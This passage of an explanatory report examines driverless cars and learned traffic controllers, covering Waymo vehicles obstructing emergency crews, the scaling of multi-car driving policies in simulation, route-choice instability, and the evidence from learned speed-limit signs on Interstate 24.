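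That makes such faults easy to reproduce and, in principle, easy to fix. But the June recall did not end the trouble at construction zones. In November 2026 several Waymos entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune reported that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways and that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Like the fault, these restrictions applied across the fleet, so cars that had made no mistake also had to leave the freeways.

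### In the way of ambulances

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) classes this as a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system lacks an ability it needs, and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo, which by then operated driverless cars in 11 US cities, as the clear target.

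In March a Waymo blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting in Austin (Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026)). During the San Francisco power cut, according to SFCTA, Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

One badly placed car can cause this kind of harm, such as blocking an ambulance, so it is not a collective effect in the same sense as a standoff. The harm still grows with the fleet. If ten times as many cars behave the same way, an ambulance will find one in its way about ten times as often, even though each car's record per mile is unchanged.

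Obstruction also gets worse when many cars need help at once, because emergency crews depend on the same company to move them. During the San Francisco power cut, the surge in requests from the cars delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The city's emergency department called the hotline 31 times that day, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. A new California law lets emergency crews order driverless cars to keep out of an area. It gives companies 30 seconds to respond, according to Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing on the power cut.

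It is unclear how well other companies would cope. Senator Edward Markey investigated several operators' remote assistance and found that their policies and required qualifications vary widely. He asked NHTSA to look into it (Markey, 2026).

The NHTSA letter shows that driverless cars have repeatedly got in the way, but gives no number of incidents or miles. Human drivers block ambulances too, and can be fined or jailed for it. There is no published rate for either group. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it has per remote assistant.

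## How far has distributed control been scaled?

Waymo's fleet is about forty times the size of the one in the Tennessee test, but there is no public evidence that its cars work together to improve traffic flow. Research projects with this aim are large in other ways. Scale can mean the amount of simulated driving used to develop a policy, the number of cars the policy controls at once in one scene, the size of the road network, or the number of cars on real roads.

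### Four kinds of scale

Simulated experience has grown fastest, because graphics processors can run many small scenes in parallel. The simulator in *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) computes over a million steps a second, each moving one road user forward by a fraction of a second. A scene can hold hundreds of road users, and the processor runs hundreds of scenes at once. Much of the speed comes from skipping unnecessary work. For example, checking every pair of cars for collisions in a scene of 100 would take 4,950 checks, so the simulator first rules out pairs that are far apart.

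Training is much slower than simulation because a network has to choose every action and then learn from the results. In training, Kazemkhani and colleagues processed about 30 million steps an hour, less than 1% of the simulator's top speed. After 15 hours, the cars reached 95% of their goals on 1,000 training scenes, a result the researchers call far below human ability.

Choosing training scenes better saves much of this time. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in GPUDrive and repeated the scenes from which the cars had most to learn. One of their measures of this is p(1 − p), where p is the share of cars that reach their goal, so a scene that half the cars solve scores 0.25 and one that 95% solve scores about 0.05. This kind of selection reached a 99% success rate a billion steps sooner than picking scenes at random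 and cut training time by 77%.

The number of cars in one scene has grown much less. The self-play projects trained with 32 to 150 road users at once, and only ten of the 200 cars in the CIRCLES team's simulated line ran the learned policy.

The largest road networks appear in work on *eco-driving*, which means adjusting speed to save fuel, for example by slowing early to reach a traffic light when it turns green. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 16,334 junctions with traffic lights in ten US cities. In *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024), the same group estimated the possible savings at 6,011 junctions in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

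The 100 cars in Tennessee still seem to be the largest test on real roads of a learned policy for smoothing traffic, and they produced only about 1% of the data points that the cameras recorded. Since March 2024, another learned system has controlled overhead speed limit signs, instead of cars, on the same highway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment…* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers its first six months.

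| Study | Simulated experience | Controlled at once in one scene | Road network | On real roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemkhani and colleagues, GPUDrive | about 450 million steps in 15 hours | up to hundreds of road users | 1,000 recorded scenes | none |
| Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, self-play | one day on one graphics processor | up to 64 cars | short recorded scenes | none |
| Sisask and colleagues, Tartu | 57 to 630 years of driving | 32 cars | 436 km of lanes, 200 m square at a time | none |
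| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, GIGAFLOW | 9,500 years of driving | up to 150 road users | simulated towns | none |
| Jang and colleagues, Tennessee cars | replays of recorded highway drives | 10 cars in a line of 200 | one motorway lane | up to 100 cars for a week |
| Jayawardana and colleagues, IntersectionZoo | about a million scenarios available | a third of the cars at one junction | 16,334 junctions, one at a time | none |
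| Jayawardana and colleagues, three cities | about a million scenarios tested | 10 to 100% of the cars at one junction | 6,011 junctions, one at a time | none |
| Zhang and colleagues, speed limits | two-hour simulated rush hours | 8 signs in training, 34 in testing | 17 miles of motorway | 67 signs since 2024, no controlled cars |

The policies with the most experience have never left the simulator, and the two systems that reached the road trained on comparatively simple traffic.

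### What one more car costs

A shared policy with local observations is easy to run on a large fleet. In the three-city study, each automated car receives its own speed, the timing of the traffic light, a short description of the junction, and the speed, distance and turn signals of at most six neighbours. These are the nearest cars ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes on either side. The number of inputs doesn't grow with the fleet, so each car does the same amount of computing however large the fleet is.

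A central controller for the 67 signs on Interstate 24, which can each show five speed limits from 30 to 70 mph, would have to choose among about 7 × 10⁴⁶ combinations. With the shared policy, each sign chooses among five limits using five numbers: the average speed and *occupancy* (the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor) near the sign, the same two measurements near the next sign upstream, and the limit that the next sign downstream has just chosen. The signs therefore decide in sequence, but a few dozen short calculations fit easily into the 30 seconds between updates.

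The computation needed for training does not stay constant in this way, because a simulator has to move every car. Zhang and colleagues chose by trial and error to train with eight signs, to balance results against computing time, and then copied the same weights to all 67.

Keeping the computation per car constant also does not determine the quality of the traffic. A car's input can include six neighbours at any fleet size, but how those neighbours behave depends on how many of them run the same policy.

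### Why good results may not carry over

*Density* changes first, and denser traffic leaves less room to open a gap or glide towards a red light. Across the junctions in the three-city study, savings fell as more cars arrived, and rose with longer lanes and higher speed limits. On motorways, He and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a single wave-absorbing car works only if less traffic arrives than the road can carry. Under that condition a wave would soon die out anyway, whereas waves on real motorways travel tens of kilometres.

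The *penetration rate* has less predictable effects. Jayawardana and colleagues estimate that eco-driving by all cars would cut CO₂ emissions at junctions by 11 to 22%, depending on the city. With 10% of cars taking part, the saving would be 25 to 50% as large. At every penetration rate, a fifth of the junctions produced about 70% of the savings, but these were mostly different junctions at each rate. A longer green phase reduced the savings when few cars took part and increased them when all did. If a city equipped the junctions that save the most at today's penetration rate, other junctions might save more once more cars took part.

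Learned controllers mostly do not handle lane changes. In the three-city study, a hand-written rule decides when to change lanes and takes over the car's speed control during the change. In the Tennessee simulations, lane changes by other drivers halved the fuel gain on one recording.

The hardest change to test is feedback through the network. A junction that lets more cars through can fill the next road until the queue backs up and blocks the junction. Since optimizing a whole city at once is intractable, Jayawardana and colleagues optimized each junction separately, then checked that it let through at least as many cars as it would with human drivers, that the queues on the next road left room for the extra cars, and that waiting times at the previous junction did not rise. If a policy failed any check, they replaced it with simulated human drivers and counted no saving.

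The researchers regard the result as a lower bound because better policies could save more. But in each simulation the automated cars practised eco-driving at only one junction, while simulated humans drove normally at the junctions around it. If every junction changed at once, cars would arrive in patterns that did not occur in the simulations. For each scenario, the researchers also simulated human driving and up to 14 learned policies, then kept the best result. Choosing the best of up to 15 noisy results tends to overstate the benefit unless the final figures come from fresh runs.

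### One policy for every junction

IntersectionZoo tests whether a single learned policy can handle scenarios that differ in lanes, slopes, speed limits, traffic, weather and the share of automated cars. Jayawardana and colleagues automated a third of the cars and trained policies on 282 junctions in Salt Lake City and, separately, on 621 in Atlanta. They tested each policy in its own city and counted no saving wherever fewer cars got through.

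One study compared four learning methods: ordinary PPO, PPO with a central critic, a graph-based method, and *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), an algorithm that reuses data recorded earlier in training. On many of the roads leading into junctions, all four produced more emissions or less throughput than simulated human drivers. DDPG did so least often, although old data should become misleading when many cars learn at once. The simulated drivers also did better than the two simpler methods, PPO and DDPG, in almost all tests on combinations of conditions that had never occurred together in training. Policies trained in Salt Lake City also did poorly in Atlanta.

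The same researchers used a different approach to achieve the 11 to 22% saving in the three-city study. They sorted the training scenarios into 28 groups by number of lanes, signal phases and share of automated cars. For each group they trained two policies, one with a heavier penalty for stopping, giving 56 in total, with human driving as the fallback. A carmaker using this approach would need to know which policy suits each junction and switch policies as the share of automated cars grew.

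### Replacing neighbours with an average

*Mean-field* methods make learning in large groups easier by replacing a car's neighbours with their average. A central critic normally estimates the value of a situation s from the actions of all N cars,

Q(s, a₁, a₂, …, a_N)

A mean-field critic uses only car i's own action and the average action ā of the cars around it,

Q(s, aᵢ, ā)

If ten neighbouring cars each choose one of three gap settings, there are 59,049 combinations when it matters which car chose what, but only 66 when only the number of cars choosing each setting matters.

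When there are very many cars, designers can train one car against a traffic density instead of individual vehicles. They then calculate the density that would result if every car drove that way, retrain the car against it, and repeat until the resulting density matches the one used in training. The policy then fits the traffic it creates, which training a single car among human drivers does not ensure. However, this process may not converge.

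Averages work badly when a single neighbour matters. If nine cars ahead drive at 20 metres per second and the tenth has stopped, their average speed is 18, which looks like ordinary traffic. An average also loses the order of the cars, which matters because a wave grows from each car to the next. In small groups, actual shares differ more from their expected values. If each car is in a certain lane with a probability of 30%, the actual share in that lane typically differs from 30% by about 5 percentage points in a group of 100 cars and by 14 in a group of ten.

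*Graph-based* policies represent each neighbour separately. Each car is a node in a graph, linked to nearby cars. The network processes the information from every neighbour with the same weights, combines the results, and may repeat this several times. After three rounds, information has crossed three links, or 75 metres if the cars are 25 metres apart. The number of weights does not grow with the fleet, and the computing per car depends only on how many neighbours it has. On the road, however, each round may need a radio message, and at ten messages a second, the most distant information is 0.3 seconds old after three rounds.

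This extra structure did not help in IntersectionZoo, where the graph-based method generalized worse than ordinary PPO. The test does not show how graph-based policies would perform on motorways, where the order of the cars matters more.

### When many cars choose their routes

Averages suit route choice better, because a driver cares how busy a road is and not who is on it. But route choice also gives a fleet a way to unsettle a whole network. Take an example with invented numbers. Every day 1,000 cars choose between two roads, and if x of them take road A, the trips last, in minutes,

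A: 10 + 0.02x

B: 15 + 0.01(1000 − x)

With 500 cars on each road, both trips take 20 minutes and nobody gains by switching. Suppose that one day 600 cars take road A, so that it takes 22 minutes and road B takes 19. If all the cars run a policy that picks the previous day's faster road, all 1,000 take road B the next day and need 25 minutes. The day after that, they all take road A and need 30.

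Slower adaptation prevents this. Let k be the number of cars that switch roads for each minute of difference, and d the number of cars above 500 on road A. The two trips then differ by 0.03d minutes, and the imbalance on the following day is

d_next = (1 − 0.03k) · d

It dies out if k is below about 67 and grows if k is above that. If 1% of human drivers and 10% of automated cars switch for each minute of difference, k is 10 with only human drivers and 100 with only automated cars, and the network becomes unstable once automated cars exceed about 63% of traffic.

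A small trial would give no warning because it would look like an improvement. With 5% automated cars, the imbalance shrinks each day to 57% of its size the day before, compared with 70% for human drivers alone.

A fleet with a shared reward could in principle cut the average travel time from 20 minutes to 19.8 at best, by putting 417 cars on road A, but the cars on road B would then take 2.5 minutes longer than those on road A. That 0.2-minute gain is small next to the 5 to 10 minutes lost when everyone switches together. Eco-driving estimates leave out this feedback because they take the number of cars at each junction as given.

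### Speed limits that learn

The speed limit signs on Interstate 24 are the closest thing to a long-running system of many learned controllers on a real road. They are spaced about half a mile apart along 17 miles, in both directions. They made about 34 million decisions in their first six months, and CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* gives 70 million for the first year. The system does not control the cars, and each driver decides whether to obey the signs.

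Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a seven-mile simulated stretch with a busy on-ramp, where only 5% of drivers followed the posted limits. The reward penalized high limits in congestion, encouraged gradual reductions before a jam, and favoured high limits when traffic allowed them. They then deployed the policy on the road with several hand-written rules constraining its choices. One rule removes any choice more than 10 mph above the next sign downstream. If a sign shows 30 mph, the three before it can show at most 40, 50 and 60, so drivers get the first warning a mile and a half before the 30 mph sign.

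The other rules override the policy when a limit would be too far from the actual traffic speed, exceed the legal maximum, or rise briefly between two lower limits. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's choices took effect up to 98% of the time. That figure excludes signs with a lower legal maximum and covers all hours, and for most of the day the right choice is the highest limit. In the rush hours, the policy's choices took effect 93% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound.

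The evidence that the learned policy gives better warnings than the previous rule-based system is fairly convincing. Over 15 weekday mornings, the older program ran on the same sensor data without controlling the signs. When a car was about to slow below 30 mph, the learned policy had already posted 30 mph in 88.6% of cases, while the rules would have done so in 74.4%. False warnings were almost equally rare. The policy also reacted to unexpected jams in less than a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the rules. These results were scored on detailed camera data from I-24 MOTION. When Zhang and colleagues instead scored the policy on the coarser radar data that it also used as input, its success rate rose to a misleading 98%.

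The evidence on crashes is weaker. In the year after the signs started, crashes where the signs were showing reduced limits fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14%. Crashes where the signs were not showing reduced limits rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month, or 12%. The 26% reduction in the paper's abstract seems to be the sum of these two changes, which assumes that crashes would have risen everywhere without the signs. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%. If crashes happen independently, a difference as large as the 14% fall would arise by chance about one time in eight. *Secondary crashes*, which happen in the queue behind an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, and chance does not explain that drop well.

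The learned policy can explain at most part of these changes, because it controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of that year, after the rule-based system had run them for almost nine.

Two U.S. Department of Transportation summaries of the corridor give different accounts of the wider benefits. *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports that traffic volume rose by 8% with almost no change in travel times, and that the benefits were worth 4.98 times the costs. *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026), which covers a wider set of improvements, puts the benefits at $1.13 for each dollar spent. It reports 18.1% fewer crashes after the signs were in place, but westbound travel time rose from 26 to 32.5 minutes.

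Part of the gap comes from the different time periods and discount rates. The less favourable estimate uses ten years and 7%, and the other uses 15 years and 3.1%. This difference alone makes the same yearly benefit worth about 1.7 times as much in the second estimate. The rest of the gap comes from the yearly benefits, which are about 30 million dollars in one evaluation and 10 million in crash savings in the other.

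None of these figures shows that the signs dissolve traffic waves. Tennessee's traffic managers required the limits to stay close to actual speeds so that drivers could understand them. This rules out the much lower limits that could dissolve a wave by reducing the flow of cars into it. A hand-designed system on 14 km of the Dutch A12 did try this, and Zhang and colleagues report that it resolved nearly 80% of the waves when active. However, according to He and colleagues, it often switched on for other kinds of jam, and the reduced limits sometimes set off new waves.

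### How much could smoothing save?

Ji and colleagues calculated a CO₂ saving of 10 to 14% for passenger cars, which gives a rough upper limit on the gain from much larger fleets. A group of cars might save more than one car whose driving is smoothed on its own, but larger gaps than they allowed would add little.

The 12% figure applies only to morning rush-hour trips that averaged less than 50 mph. If such trips produced 40% of a motorway's emissions, smoothing that cut emissions from all of them by 12% would reduce the total by about 5%.

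Nitrogen oxide emissions would fall further, by 29 to 36%, and hydrocarbon emissions by 24 to 30%, because their emission rates differ much more between hard acceleration and steady driving.

More traffic could cancel these gains. If smoothing cuts emissions per kilometre by a share s, traffic has to grow by s/(1 − s) to return total emissions to their earlier level. Growth of 5.3% would cancel a 5% cut, and traffic on Interstate 24 grew by more than that in the first year of the signs. Offsetting the cut in nitrogen oxides in congested traffic would take growth of at least 41%.

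Smoother roads attract more drivers mainly if they are also faster. Ji and colleagues kept every trip's travel time the same, so their drivers would gain only a more comfortable ride and lower fuel use. A system that raises throughput gives people a stronger reason to travel, and the extra cars can bring the waves back. A lane of the simulated Tennessee drivers carries at most about 2,160 cars an hour, at roughly 20 metres per second. If a lane running smoothly at 2,100 cars an hour attracts 5% more, demand exceeds that maximum and a queue grows by about 45 cars an hour. Speeds in the queue then fall into the range where waves grow.

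The records from Interstate 24 are inconclusive, but they give little reason to think that faster trips drew the extra traffic there. Distance driven rose by 10.3% westbound, where trips became 25% slower, and by only 3% eastbound, where they became 6% slower. The growth in traffic more likely slowed the trips.
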